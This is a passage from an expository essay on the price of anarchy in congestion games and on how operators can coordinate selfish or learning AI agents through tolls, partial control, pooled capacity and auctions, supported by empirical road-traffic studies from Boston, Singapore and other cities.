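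A weaker condition can take the place of equilibrium. In no-regret learning, an agent's average cost ends up no worse than that of the best single choice it could have stuck to throughout, judged in hindsight. Simple rules achieve this, such as choosing at random with more weight on options that have done well. Suppose such agents play T rounds with outcomes s¹ to sᵀ. Then, apart from a regret that shrinks towards zero as T grows,

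$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t C(s^t) \;\le\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \sum_i C_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}^t) \;\le\; \lambda\, C(s^*) + \mu\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_t C(s^t)$$

The first step holds because the optimal choice is one of the choices the agent could have stuck to, and the second follows from applying smoothness to each round. The same limit of λ/(1 − μ) therefore applies to the average cost. With linear costs, the average cost for learning agents stays within 5/2 times the optimum even if their choices cycle forever, and no agent needs to know the others' goals. The guarantee is weak in the early rounds, when regret may still be large. It also doesn't cover agents that react too sharply to each delay, whose choices can become chaotic.

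The same method works for value instead of cost. Vetta proved in 2002 that in a broad class of utility games, the worst equilibrium achieves at least half the best possible value, and Roughgarden shows that this bound also extends to no-regret learning. Three conditions define the games covered here:

- More activity never lowers the total value, and each action adds less the more the others already do.
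- Each agent's payoff is at least what its action adds to the total.
- The payoffs together don't exceed the total.

To prove this, let W be the total value in equilibrium and W\* the best possible value. An agent that switched alone to its action in the best outcome would earn at least the value that action adds. Because of diminishing returns, these additions total at least W\* − W across all agents. In equilibrium no agent gains by switching, so their current payoffs also total at least W\* − W. Those payoffs can't exceed W, so W is at least half of W\*.

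Two search drones that choose for themselves can end up with half the value they could have achieved. Suppose a north field and a south field are worth 1 each. Drone A can reach both, while drone B can reach only the north field and a worthless marsh. Each drone's payoff is the value it adds to the total. If A searches the north field and B searches the marsh, neither gains by switching, because B would add nothing in a field A already covers and A would still add only 1 in the south. The total is 1, but it would be 2 if A searched the south field and B searched the north.

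This bound suits a company that owns all its agents, because it can choose their payoffs. If it rewards each agent with exactly what that agent adds, both payoff conditions hold. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues note in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) that designers of learning agents already use this rule widely. A guarantee of half the value rules out very bad outcomes, but it is weak, because a coordinator could still double the result.

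### How fragile the worst equilibria are

In the three-agent example, each agent needs 5 minutes whether it stays in the bad equilibrium or goes back alone to its own machines. Hill, Collins and Brown proved in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (September 2026) that in any atomic congestion game that reaches the worst ratio for its class, every agent is likewise indifferent between its choice in the worst equilibrium and its choice in the optimum. The theorem covers a broad family of rising cost functions, with or without tolls.

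Hill and colleagues define an equilibrium's stability margin S as the total amount agents would lose if each switched alone to its choice in the socially optimal outcome, divided by the total cost of the equilibrium. The more agents would lose by switching, the less wasteful the equilibrium can be. An earlier result shows that, without tolls, the smoothness bound falls to λ/(1 − μ + S), or to 1 if that is larger. For linear costs, the bound falls from 2.5 at S = 0 to about 1.8 at S = 0.25 and 1.4 at S = 0.5. Hill and colleagues also give a method that tightens the bound further in some cases.

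Piliouras and colleagues at Google DeepMind reach a similar conclusion from the study of learning. They show that a large family of learners moves away from the worst equilibrium of the three-agent game. An agent's own machines are faster if at least one of the others uses its own, and equally fast if neither does, so the slightest doubt about the others is a reason to switch to its own. Making every first machine 10% faster makes the bad equilibrium only slightly more stable. An agent that switches alone then takes 4.7 minutes instead of 4.6, and the ratio is still 2.42, but staying is worthwhile only if the agent thinks each of the others is more than 97% likely to stay.

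Hill and colleagues infer that such equilibria are probably rare and that agents can avoid them by randomising among equally good choices. This is persuasive for the three agents, but Pigou's commuters are also indifferent between their two roads in equilibrium, and their loss persists. If some of them leave the narrow road, it gets faster and others return to it. In Sakos's version, 100 drivers have a total cost of 10,000 in the worst equilibrium, 9,901 in the best one and 7,500 in the optimum, so avoiding the worst equilibrium reduces the cost by only about 1%. The extreme ratio of 5/2 may rarely matter in practice, but the ordinary loss from congestion is more likely to persist.

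Drivers who tolerate slightly slower routes can reduce even that loss. *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?* (Cheng and Jiang, 2026) considers a trip through ten copies of Pigou's two roads, one after another. In equilibrium everybody takes the narrow road each time and needs 10 hours. If every driver instead takes the wide road exactly once, with a tenth of them doing so at each copy, every trip takes 9.1 hours, while the fastest route takes 9. Tolerating a route about 1% slower than the fastest therefore cuts everyone's travel time by 9%. Tolerance can also do harm, because Cheng and Jiang prove that with linear costs, drivers who are within 1% of their fastest route can raise or lower total travel time by about 10%.

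### Buying capacity instead of control

An operator can also pay for more capacity. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that selfish drivers take no more total time than a perfect planner would need for twice as many drivers. This holds as long as travel times never fall as traffic grows, even when the price of anarchy has no upper limit.

To see why, let C be the total travel time of selfish traffic. Suppose every road is changed to take at least its equilibrium time, even when it is empty. No driver can then make the trip faster than at equilibrium, so twice as many drivers need at least 2C in total. The change adds at most f·c(f) to the total time on a road with equilibrium traffic f and travel time c(f), and these amounts sum to C. On the real roads, a planner routing twice as many drivers therefore needs at least 2C − C = C.

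This comparison and the price of anarchy give very different results for the steepest road in the earlier table, with d = 100. Selfish drivers there take 18 times as long as the optimum. But if the planner also had to route a second group of the same size, the extra drivers would need an hour each on the wide road, and the planner's total travel time would exceed that of the original selfish drivers.

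For the server queues described earlier, whose delay is 1/(u − x), the result means that if the operator doubles every server's rate and leaves the agents alone, they do at least as well as they would under perfect control on the old servers. Roughgarden (2016), in *Over-Provisioning and Atomic Selfish Routing*, concludes that a modest technology upgrade beats dictatorial control. Doubling capacity is a major upgrade for a road network, but for rented servers it is mostly a question of money, and the operator can compare the bill with the cost of a coordinator.

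Smaller reserves help too. Roughgarden, in *The Price of Anarchy*, gives a bound for networks in which a fraction β of every link's capacity stays unused:

$$\text{price of anarchy} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\beta}}\right)$$

Two parallel links reach this bound exactly if one has the queueing delay above and the other a constant delay.

| Unused capacity | Highest possible price of anarchy | Most that a perfect planner could save |
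|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.5 | 82% |
| 5% | 2.7 | 63% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 52% |
| 25% | 1.5 | 33% |
| 50% | 1.2 | 17% |

Roughgarden describes 10% spare capacity as enough for near-optimal routing. That seems generous when the price of anarchy can still be as high as 2.1, though this is far better than having no limit. Every link must also have that spare capacity while the agents are choosing selfishly, so having it only on links that nobody wants is not enough.

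Operators can use the doubling result to put a rough ceiling on the price of anarchy without knowing the optimum. The price of anarchy at the present level of traffic is at most the total delay under selfish routing now, divided by the total delay under selfish routing at half the traffic. If the total at rush hour is five times the total at half the traffic, the price of anarchy is at most 5. This ceiling is crude, because doubling the traffic doubles the total delay even on uncongested roads. But Friedman, whose work Roughgarden and Tardos report, found that for most traffic levels between half and full, the loss is only of the order of the logarithm of this ceiling.

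The doubling result still holds for large agents if each can split its traffic over several routes, but it can fail if each must send everything along one route. For that case, Roughgarden and Tardos give networks in which a planner could serve many times the traffic with a tiny fraction of the total delay that selfish agents cause. Their examples need delays that rise very steeply with traffic. If one more agent never multiplies the delay on a link by more than 1.1, the total delay with selfish agents is at most 1.22 times what a planner would need for twice the traffic. It is therefore safer to let an agent choose its own routes if it sends thousands of small requests than if it sends a single enormous job.

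### Where a low ratio misleads

All these guarantees require the operator to know what type of cost function the system has, and apparently harmless changes can void them. For example, a machine might need 1 second for its first task and 2 seconds for every later one, because it has to reset in between. Piliouras and colleagues model its cost as 2x − 1, where x is the number of users. This cost is positive and rises with x, but its constant term is negative, so the 5/2 bound doesn't apply. They prove that with such costs the price of anarchy has no upper limit, even for two agents that have two options each. An operator who fits straight lines to measured delays may well get negative constants.

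The ratio can also change while the agents' behaviour stays the same. If Pigou's commuters all had to walk for an hour before reaching their cars, they would choose the same roads and waste the same 15 minutes on average, but the price of anarchy would fall from 4/3 to 8/7. In either case, 100,000 commuters would waste 25,000 hours a day. Even at a ratio of 1.05, a company that spends 100 million dollars a year on shared computing could save up to 4.8 million. If a scheduler costs a few hundred thousand dollars to run, a small improvement could pay for it. A low ratio is therefore the strongest argument against a coordinator when the coordinator's own cost grows in proportion to the system.

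### Knowledge that the planner doesn't have

The bounds compare selfish agents with a planner who has all the facts. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued that no planner could have all the facts about a whole society, because they exist only as scattered pieces in the minds of many people. Experts can gather scientific knowledge in one place, but much else that matters is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle this afternoon or which steamer is about to sail half empty. Reports of such facts may reach a central office too late to use. They also have to lump together things that differ, and the decision may depend on those differences.

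On Pigou's roads, a planner with outdated information can do worse than anarchy. Suppose an accident raises the time on the wide road from one hour to three. If the drivers hear of it, they all take the narrow road and need an hour each, which is also the optimum that day. A planner who hasn't heard still sends half of them along the wide road, and the average trip takes 1.75 hours. The theorem of Ao and colleagues, that one decision-maker can do at least as well as any team of delegates, doesn't apply here, because it requires the decision-maker to see every signal.

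Hayek argued that the person on the spot needs more than local knowledge. That person also has to know how a decision fits in with everybody else's, and prices provide this information. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of users economise without needing to know why it rose. The argument therefore supports independent agents connected by prices, but not agents that ignore one another.

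Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) reply in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI weakens both obstacles to central planning. It turns local know-how into data that a head office can copy, and lets the head office process far more data at once. Their early example is Mrs. Fields Cookies, a chain that used a central computer system in the 1980s to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples.

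Their model also includes a cost of centralisation that the price of anarchy ignores. Local managers who own nothing have less reason to learn what their customers like. Suppose there are N similar local units, of which the head office has the capacity to coordinate K. Let m be the factor by which coordination multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and r the share of the uncoordinated return that a manager could get without the head office. Central ownership is sure to be more efficient if

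$$m \;>\; \frac{N}{K}\left(1+\frac{N+1}{N-1}\,r\right)$$

With ten units and r = 0.2, coordination has to multiply the return by about 2.5 if the head office can handle five units, but only by 1.24 if it can handle all ten. More computing power lowers the threshold even if what the units do doesn't change.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list reasons some decisions may stay local: rare situations that leave little data, signals that arrive too late, events that no contract foresees, and laws that require a human decision. In *Would AI-enabled communism work*, a Khaleej Times column, the economist Daron Acemoglu makes a more basic objection on Hayek's behalf, that if some knowledge can never enter into statistics, even an all-powerful language model can't use it.

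Hayek's argument is weak for AI agents owned by one company, because what they know is largely text and logs, which the company can easily copy. It is much stronger for agents with different owners, who can withhold their data or misreport it. Hayek's test was whether it is easier to bring all the relevant knowledge to the centre or to give individuals the extra information they need to fit their plans together. AI makes both easier, since a system that summarises every café's sales for the head office can also tell each café what the others are doing. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that information can flow outwards in this way, but expect the centre to keep its advantage where the units' decisions depend heavily on one another.

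## The case for partial coordination: prices, advice and control of a few agents

An operator can coordinate agents without commanding all of them. It can charge agents for the delay they cause, advise them, route only some of them, pool part of the capacity they use, or have them bid for work. These methods differ in how much power and knowledge the operator needs, and one of them requires more knowledge than full control does.

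### Charging for delay

At the planner's split on Pigou's roads, one more driver on the narrow road delays the others by half an hour in total. Suppose an operator charges drivers for this delay, with a toll worth half an hour of their time. Counting the toll as time, the narrow road then takes x + 1/2 hours and the wide road still takes 1 hour, so drivers settle at x = 1/2. The average travel time falls to the optimal 45 minutes, and the operator doesn't have to tell anyone which road to take.

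The same rule works on larger networks. If a road with traffic x takes c(x) hours, one more driver delays the others by x·c′(x) in total. A driver who pays for that delay faces a cost of

$$c(x) + x\,c'(x)$$

Suppose each road charges a toll of x·c′(x), where x is the traffic on the road and c(x) is the travel time per driver. A driver's travel time plus toll then equals the rate at which the road's total travel time, x·c(x), grows with traffic, so drivers looking for the cheapest route compare roads as a planner would. *Stackelberg Routing in Arbitrary Networks* (Bonifaci, Harks and Schäfer, 2010) credits this result to the economist Martin Beckmann and co-authors. It requires that all drivers value their time equally.

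Tolls also prevent the slowdown in Braess's paradox. If each narrow stretch in that example carries a toll worth half an hour, a driver who takes the link crosses both stretches and pays twice. Counting both time and tolls, the link is then worse than an old route as soon as anybody uses it, so it stays empty, and the operator doesn't need to know which link is harmful.

To set the toll, the operator needs to know how much traffic each road carries and how steeply its travel time rises with traffic, but not who is driving or where they are going. A moderately wrong toll still achieves most of the saving. On Pigou's roads, a toll worth 15 or 45 minutes recovers three quarters of the possible saving, though a toll worth an hour empties the narrow road and recovers nothing.

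Deciding who gets the money is a harder problem. With the half-hour toll, every driver still bears a cost of one hour, counting the toll. That is the same as under anarchy, so the whole saving goes to the operator unless it returns the revenue. Returning it in equal shares would give each driver the equivalent of 15 minutes. On these two roads, an operator interested only in revenue would choose the same toll, so efficient traffic doesn't show that the operator is serving the drivers.

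Drivers also value time differently. Suppose half of Pigou's commuters value an hour at 30 dollars and the other half at 10. Any toll between 5 and 15 dollars puts the first group on the narrow road and the second on the wide one. This minimizes total travel time, but the people with the slow trip may be those with less money. Bonifaci and colleagues report that tolls can produce the optimal traffic even with such differences, at least where all drivers share one origin and one destination. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan, 2025) raises the same concern about fairness. It adds that the measured benefits of road pricing come mainly from people making fewer trips rather than from the same trips taking better routes.

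A company that owns all the agents has neither problem. The toll can be a number that each agent's program adds to its costs, and no money has to change hands.

### Advice to agents that are still learning

Carissimo and colleagues ask whether information could achieve the same result without money. They cite a proof that when fully rational agents share a congested network and each has a negligible effect on traffic, private recommendations can lead only to outcomes that would be equilibria anyway. Agents that are still learning are easier to influence.

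In their simulations, between 100 and 900 agents repeatedly choose routes on Braess's network with the link open. Before each of 10,000 rounds, a recommender sends every agent one signal from a fixed set. The signals have no built-in meaning. Each agent keeps a table of estimates of how good each route is after each signal, and usually takes the route with the best estimate for the signal it received. After the trip, it moves that estimate a tenth of the way towards the result. Agents also try routes at random, but less often as the rounds go on.

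The recommender can see every agent's table. If an agent's estimates favour the link after a red signal and the upper route after a blue one, the recommender can send blue to steer the agent to the upper route. Having more signals makes it more likely that one of them leads to the intended route. The recommender also picks signals that will lower an agent's estimate of the link, which Carissimo and colleagues describe as tricking the agent into rating the link worse than it is. The signals have to keep changing, because an agent that always gets the same one learns just as it would with none.

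Without signals, the agents' average trip took between 1.5 hours, the optimum, and 2 hours, the equilibrium. Signals chosen at random made trips longer, and with only three of them the agents settled at the equilibrium. Well-chosen signals from a set of three did about as well as no signals, while a set of 93 brought the average trip very close to 1.5 hours.

This shows that steering is possible in principle, but the result comes from one small network and assumes an adviser who knows both the optimum and every agent's private estimates. Carissimo and colleagues call that assumption unrealistic. They also warn that the same technique could steer agents towards any other goal, and that it may work by confusing them. They suspect it would fail on no-regret learners, which payments can steer. If so, advice will become less effective as agents get better at learning, while prices will still work.

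### Routing only some of the traffic

A planner may control a share α of the traffic, such as a fleet of self-driving taxis or the data that an internet provider routes itself. The planner routes that share first, and everyone else then takes the fastest route available. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and the others respond. A toll-setter is also a leader, and *Zeroth-Order Stackelberg Control in Combinatorial Congestion Games* (2026) uses the same model for road tolls, charges for entering a city and prices on telecommunication links.

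Roughgarden proposed a rule for parallel roads. The planner works out the optimum for all the traffic and then fills the slowest roads first, each up to its optimal level, until it runs out of cars to place. The fast roads need no help, since selfish drivers will use them anyway. Bonifaci and colleagues report that for linear travel times this brings the price of anarchy down to at most

$$\frac{4}{3+\alpha}$$

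The limit is 4/3 when the planner controls none of the traffic, 8/7 (about 1.14) when it controls half, and 1 when it controls all of it. On parallel roads where travel time can depend on traffic in any way, selfish routing alone has no limit, but the rule guarantees a limit of 1/α, where α is the share of traffic the planner controls.

Pigou's roads need less control than these limits suggest. A planner who controls half the cars can reach the full optimum by sending them all along the wide road, since the others then take the narrow one. With steeper congestion, a smaller share is enough. In the earlier table, the share is 21% for d = 10 and less than 5% for d = 100. The controlled cars still take an hour, and everyone else has a faster trip.

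However, partial control can achieve nothing. Suppose the narrow road takes 2x hours. Selfish drivers then split evenly between the roads and every trip takes an hour. If a planner sends half the cars along the wide road, the other half fill the narrow road and every trip still takes an hour. The planner has only replaced drivers who would have taken the wide road anyway. The planner must control more than half the cars to make a difference, and three quarters to reach the optimum. Controlling half the cars therefore leaves the ratio at exactly 8/7, the worst the formula allows.

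On networks with more complicated layouts, a planner can instead put a share α of the optimal traffic on every route. *Stackelberg Routing of Autonomous Cars in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks* (2022), which adapts this rule to roads shared by self-driving and human-driven cars, gives its bound. With linear travel times, it holds for any network:

$$\text{price of anarchy} \;\le\; \frac{(1+\sqrt{1-\alpha})^2}{2(1+\sqrt{1-\alpha})-1}$$

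| Share the planner controls | Limit for linear delays, parallel roads | Limit for linear delays, any network | Limit for any delays, parallel roads | Capacity needed to match full control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.33 | 1.33 | none | 2.00 times |
| 25% | 1.23 | 1.27 | 4.00 | 1.87 times |
| 50% | 1.14 | 1.21 | 2.00 | 1.71 times |
| 75% | 1.07 | 1.13 | 1.33 | 1.50 times |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 times |

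The last column extends the earlier result that doubling the speed of every server beats perfect control of the old ones. Bonifaci and colleagues proved that a planner who controls a share α of the traffic needs to multiply capacity by only 1 + √(1 − α) for the same guarantee. The savings are small at first. Controlling a quarter of the traffic reduces the extra capacity needed from 100% to 87%, so an operator who can rent servers cheaply may prefer to rent them.

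If a network can have any layout and its delays any shape, controlling part of the traffic doesn't guarantee any limit on the price of anarchy. Bonifaci and colleagues constructed a family of networks, each with one origin and one destination, in which the price of anarchy grows in proportion to the network's size whatever the planner does, even if it controls 99% of the traffic. The reason is easiest to see with many separate groups of travellers. A planner that controls less than all the traffic must leave selfish travellers in at least one group, and they have a reason to use a road where they hold up another group. However, Swamy's *The Effectiveness of Stackelberg Strategies and Tolls for Network Congestion Games* proves a limit of 1 + 1/α, where α is the share of traffic the planner controls, for networks with one origin and one destination in which roads join only end to end or side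 by side.

Bonifaci and colleagues report a related result by Chen and Kempe on agents that give some weight β to everyone's average delay as well as their own. If all agents do so, the price of anarchy is at most 1/β on any network, for a broad class of delays. If a fixed share of the agents is entirely selfish, this guarantee no longer holds, however considerate the rest are, so it is safer to design every agent with a little concern for others than to design most of them with a lot.

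### Pooling a little capacity

Agents can also lose time without being selfish, when one server is idle while another has a long queue. Tsitsiklis and Xu (2011), in *On the Power of (even a little) Centralization in Distributed Processing*, studied how much central capacity is needed to prevent this. In their system, tasks arrive randomly at each of many stations, at an average rate of λ per second, and the whole system can process one task per station per second. A share p of this capacity belongs to a central server that always helps the station with the longest queue. The rest is divided equally among local servers, which each serve only their own station.

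Let s_i be the share of stations with at least i tasks, and count only the tasks that are in i-th place or further back. Such tasks appear at a rate of λs_{i−1} per station, because an arrival counts if it joins at least i − 1 others. Local servers reduce their number at the rate (1 − p)s_i, and the central server reduces it at the rate p for as long as there are any. In a steady state these rates balance:

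$$\lambda s_{i-1} = (1-p)\,s_i + p$$

Without a central server, p is 0 and s_i is λ to the power i, which shrinks but never reaches zero. At 99% load, two thirds of the stations have at least 40 tasks. With any positive p, the equation subtracts a positive amount at each step, so s_i reaches zero at a finite length, and in a very large system practically no queue is longer. With 5% of capacity pooled, that length is 39 tasks at the same load.

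| Load (λ) | Average queue, nothing pooled | 5% pooled | 20% pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| 99% | 99 | 24 | 9.6 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 59 | 19 |

As the load λ approaches 100%, the average queue grows like 1/(1 − λ) without pooling, but only like the logarithm of 1/(1 − λ) once any fixed share is pooled. Raising the load from 90% to 99%, or from 99% to 99.9%, makes the queue about ten times longer without pooling, whereas with pooling each step adds a roughly constant number of tasks. The result strictly applies to an unlimited number of stations, but simulations with 100 came close to it.

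The same mathematics describes a system in which one central server does all the work. It serves the longest queue in a share p of cases and otherwise picks a station without checking the queues. A scheduler that checks the whole system for one decision in 20 would therefore produce the queues in the 5% column. This is strong support for a small amount of central capacity, provided that any server can do any task and the central server can take work from every station.

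### Agents that bid for work

An operator can use a market to let the agents decide who should do what. In the sequential auctions of *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (October 2026), developed mainly at Google DeepMind, agents buy and sell half-finished tasks. The highest bidder pays the previous holder, works on the task and sells the result to the next agent. The agent that completes the task collects the reward. An agent's profit is what it receives minus the purchase price and the cost of running its model, so it has an incentive to make improvements that later buyers will value.

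In one test, a successful translation from French to English earned a dollar. Translating directly cost 50 cents, while going through Spanish cost 2 cents. The market settled on the cheaper route when agents competed for each step, but collapsed when each step had only one agent. A sole buyer could offer almost nothing, so the seller couldn't cover its costs and went bankrupt. The agent that had sold to the bankrupt one then lost its own buyer, and the failure spread backwards through the chain.

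In a test of answering questions from four separate collections of documents, a market of small models answered 73.4% correctly. A single agent that used the same model and planned its own searches got 48.4%. An agent with a much larger model got 78.8%, but cost about ten times as much as the market. On difficult mathematics problems, the auction scored 74.8% and a prompted orchestrator 72.6%, for a similar amount of work. But the results depend heavily on how the agents learn to bid. With another standard learning method, the document market got only 40%, less than the single small agent.

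These agents learned from experience what a task was worth to them. Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, tested whether language models, when asked, can estimate how likely they are to succeed. They use an example with two agents to show why this matters. Suppose a finished task is worth 10 dollars. A cheap agent costs 1 dollar and can solve half of all tasks, while a better one costs 3 dollars and can solve 80%, independently of the first. Always using the better agent yields an average of 5 dollars per task after costs, and so does always running both. If each agent correctly predicts whether it can solve the task, the market can use the cheap one whenever it would succeed, the better one when only it would succeed, and neither when both would fail. This raises the average to 7.30 dollars, and the gain comes entirely from the agents' accurate predictions about themselves.

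Six models forecast their success on 93 real software problems. Each solved between 75% and 81% of the problems, but their average forecasts ranged from 61% to 93%. Only two forecast better than someone who knew just the average success rate. All six underestimated how much text they would process, one by a factor of about 30.

Such errors are costly at auction. In the simulated auctions, a failure cost the agent 2 dollars, and the buyer's maximum price was a random amount up to 1 dollar. GPT-5.2 gave itself a 63% chance of success on average. An agent with that forecast needs at least 1.16 dollars to break even, which is more than any buyer would pay. At GPT-5.2's real success rate of 81%, it would need only 48 cents plus running costs. GPT-5.2 won 5% of its auctions and made less than a cent per task. With perfect self-knowledge, it would have made 38 cents per task.

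Fradkin and Krishnan also compared a market with a central router, using the same six models on 50 problems. The router solved 27 and the market 23, but an earlier run of the same market had solved 29, so the difference is within the variation between runs. When each model received a summary of its past record before bidding, the market solved 28. The six models are now well behind the strongest ones, and newer models may estimate their own abilities more accurately.

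Bidding can also be part of an agent's training. In Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms*, agents bid between 0 and 1 for each turn, and the highest bidder acts. The bid is also the share of later rewards that the agent passes back to whoever acted before it. Suppose one agent bids 0.5 and gathers wood, then a second bids 0.8, makes a tool and earns 10 points. The second agent keeps 2 points and passes 8 back to the first, which keeps 4. No agent receives the remaining 4 because nobody acted earlier. Each agent learns from the points it keeps. To learn when to bid, an agent replays the same situation with a lower bid, so that the runner-up acts instead, and compares the results.

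After training with the same amount of computation, teams of three beat a single agent on new cases in all three settings: making an iron pickaxe in the game Minecraft (41.5 points against 20.3), guiding a robot (1.23 against 0.52) and answering research questions (21% against 9%). For the pickaxe task, Xu and colleagues then kept the trained skills fixed and replaced only the learned bidding that chose the next agent. Taking turns scored 23.8, and the best alternative scored 25.4. None of the alternatives was a central orchestrator trained for the job, so the experiment supports learned bidding over fixed or untrained rules but doesn't show how it compares with learned central control.

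### How much of a centre remains

A critic can fairly object that a toll-setter, an adviser or an auctioneer is itself a central coordinator. The usual reply is that it has less power than a planner. A toll-setter can't force anyone off the narrow road, and a driver with an emergency can pay to use it. A planner would first have to hear about the emergency and believe it.

The reply is less convincing about how much the centre needs to know. A toll needs local measurements, and the pooled server only needs to find the longest queue. But controlling a fraction of the traffic or giving advice limits the centre's power without making its task any easier. A planner who routes a tenth of the traffic has to work out the optimum for all of it, just as a full planner would, and Carissimo and colleagues' adviser must also know what every agent believes.

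Markets can reintroduce central coordination through the services that support them. The DeepMind auctions for language tasks rely on a central assessor, a model that rates how relevant each agent is before it bids. The assessor accounted for nearly half the market's running cost in the document test, and about 94% in a test where agents had to combine facts from several paragraphs. In the second test, the market was about as accurate as a single agent with the same model (85.0% against 84.8%) but cost eight times as much. Fradkin and Krishnan's market also depends on an operator, who scores the bids and assigns the work. Fradkin and Krishnan expect mature markets to combine bids with central records of how reliable each agent has been. Xu and colleagues' agents need no coordinator while they work, but somebody has to train them together and replay their shared situations, which is hard to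 arrange among competing owners.

The design with the least central machinery comes from *Ripple Effect Protocol* (Chopra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025). Agents tell their neighbours what they have decided and how that decision would change if conditions did. A shop might order 120 units and add that it would order 15 more if demand rose by 10%. In a simulated supply chain where demand suddenly doubled, this cut total costs by 42% compared with agents that exchanged only their decisions and reasons, and orders settled within three or four rounds instead of more than ten. Chopra and colleagues didn't compare it with a central planner. Someone has to write the protocol and persuade independent owners to adopt it, but after that it needs no central operator.

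## How much selfish drivers lose on real roads

Researchers have estimated the price of anarchy on real road networks from speed records, phone data and sensors that commuters wore. Most estimates are well below the theoretical limits, which are 4/3 if travel time rises linearly with traffic and 2.15 if it rises with the fourth power of traffic. But the estimates vary. For Boston and its surroundings, three groups of researchers estimated 1.05, 1.30 and about 1.5, which would mean that a perfect planner could cut travel time by 5%, 23% or about 33%.

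### Three estimates for Boston

Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, modelled Boston's main roads as 88 intersections and 246 one-way links. Delay on each road rises with the tenth power of traffic, so that a road at capacity takes 20% longer to drive than an empty one, and a road 20% over capacity takes more than twice as long. They sent all the traffic from Harvard Square to Boston Common and varied the volume. The ratio of total travel time in the selfish equilibrium to total travel time in the optimum peaked at 1.30, with 10,000 vehicles an hour. Similar models of one journey in London and one in New York gave peaks of 1.24 and 1.28. In the worst possible network with delays that rise this steeply, the ratio would be 3.51.

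The study also found cases of Braess's paradox, in which closing a link in the road network shortens the average trip. At 10,000 vehicles an hour, Boston had six such links. London had seven and New York had twelve. The harmful links can change with the start and end of the journey, so these results don't show which roads a city should close. The models also leave out all traffic except the vehicles making that one journey, and the figure of 1.30 is for the volume at which selfish routing does worst.

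Çolak, Lima and González (2016), in *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, modelled the morning peak in five metropolitan areas. They inferred where people live and work from at least three weeks of mobile phone records, scaled the trips up to the whole population, and put them on OpenStreetMap road maps. The ratios in the last column are calculated from their average travel times.

| City | Empty roads | Optimum | Selfish equilibrium | Price of anarchy |
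|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rio de Janeiro | 20.6 | 32.1 | 34.7 | 1.08 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 21.1 | 31.0 | 33.6 | 1.08 |
| Boston | 19.3 | 26.2 | 27.5 | 1.05 |
| Lisbon | 22.4 | 28.3 | 30.4 | 1.07 |
| Porto | 15.3 | 18.2 | 19.3 | 1.06 |

The average Boston commuter loses 8.2 minutes to congestion, and optimal routing would recover only 1.3 of them. Across the five cities, selfish routing accounts for between 16% and 28% of the time lost in congestion. The rest would remain under optimal routing because too many people drive at once. Çolak and colleagues point out that the average saving of one to three minutes is smaller than the ordinary variation from weather, events and traffic lights, so most drivers wouldn't notice it. Some would, because tens of thousands of trips could become ten minutes shorter and others longer.

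Drivers could achieve much of this saving by giving a little weight to the delay they cause others. In a small example with 100 drivers, Çolak and colleagues had each driver choose a route by adding to the travel time on each road a fraction of the delay that one more car causes others there. A fraction of 10% achieved about 40% of the possible saving, and 20% achieved about 60%. Small fractions also produced large gains in the five cities.

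In *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2018) used the average speed on more than 13,000 road segments in eastern Massachusetts for every minute of 2012, along with the roads' capacities, to infer how many vehicles used each road. They still needed to know how steeply travel time rises with traffic and where the drivers were going.

To find the travel-time curve, they assumed that every driver was already on the fastest available route and searched for the curve under which the inferred traffic was closest to an equilibrium. To work out where drivers were going, they started with a rough estimate of the trips between each pair of places and adjusted it step by step to bring their model's predicted equilibrium closer to the inferred traffic. They could then compute the optimum from the curve and the trips.

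For afternoon traffic in April 2012, the average ratio was about 1.5 in each of three highway networks, which had 24, 74 and 258 links. In the 74-link network, the daily ratio ranged from close to 1 to above 2.2.

This estimate deserves less weight for several reasons. The daily ratios for the 74-link network had no obvious correlation with those for the 258-link network that contains it, although both describe the same roads on the same days. The method also calculates the selfish total from the inferred traffic but the optimum from the estimated trips. If the trip estimate is too low, the optimum covers too few drivers and the ratio comes out too high, while an estimate that is too high has the opposite effect. In a test on a network whose true trips were known, the adjustment removed more than half of the mismatch in traffic but brought the estimated trips only slightly closer to the truth.

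Çolak and colleagues avoid this mismatch by computing both totals from the same trips and roads. They also cover whole cities, whereas Youn and colleagues cover one journey at its worst traffic volume. Çolak and colleagues' estimate of 1.05 is therefore the best of the three for an operator who wants to route a whole city. However, it also depends on a model, whose travel times were generally longer than those of an online map service.

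Zhang and colleagues propose three ways to reduce the loss, two of which change how routes are chosen. A central system could choose routes for connected self-driving cars. Navigation apps could also rank routes by travel time plus the delay a driver causes others. An ideal toll would charge drivers for that delay, while the apps would only count it in their rankings. Such an app would sometimes recommend a slower route, which would give its users a reason to switch to a competitor.

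The third proposal is to improve roads where it would help most. In the 24-link network, the same three links ranked highest both for making the road faster and for adding lanes. But the ranking is based on the mathematical quantity that selfish traffic minimises, not total travel time, so even a top-ranked improvement could make total travel time worse through Braess's paradox.

### What commuters in Singapore did

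*How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017) measured trips in Singapore directly. For up to four days, 15,875 students from 89 schools wore sensors that recorded their location every 13 seconds. Software identified 32,588 morning trips from home to school. It inferred whether each student went by car, bus or metro from speed, acceleration and distance to stops, and was right about 85% of the time. Monnot and colleagues then used Google Directions to estimate how long the best route would take on a weekday morning and on a quiet Sunday.

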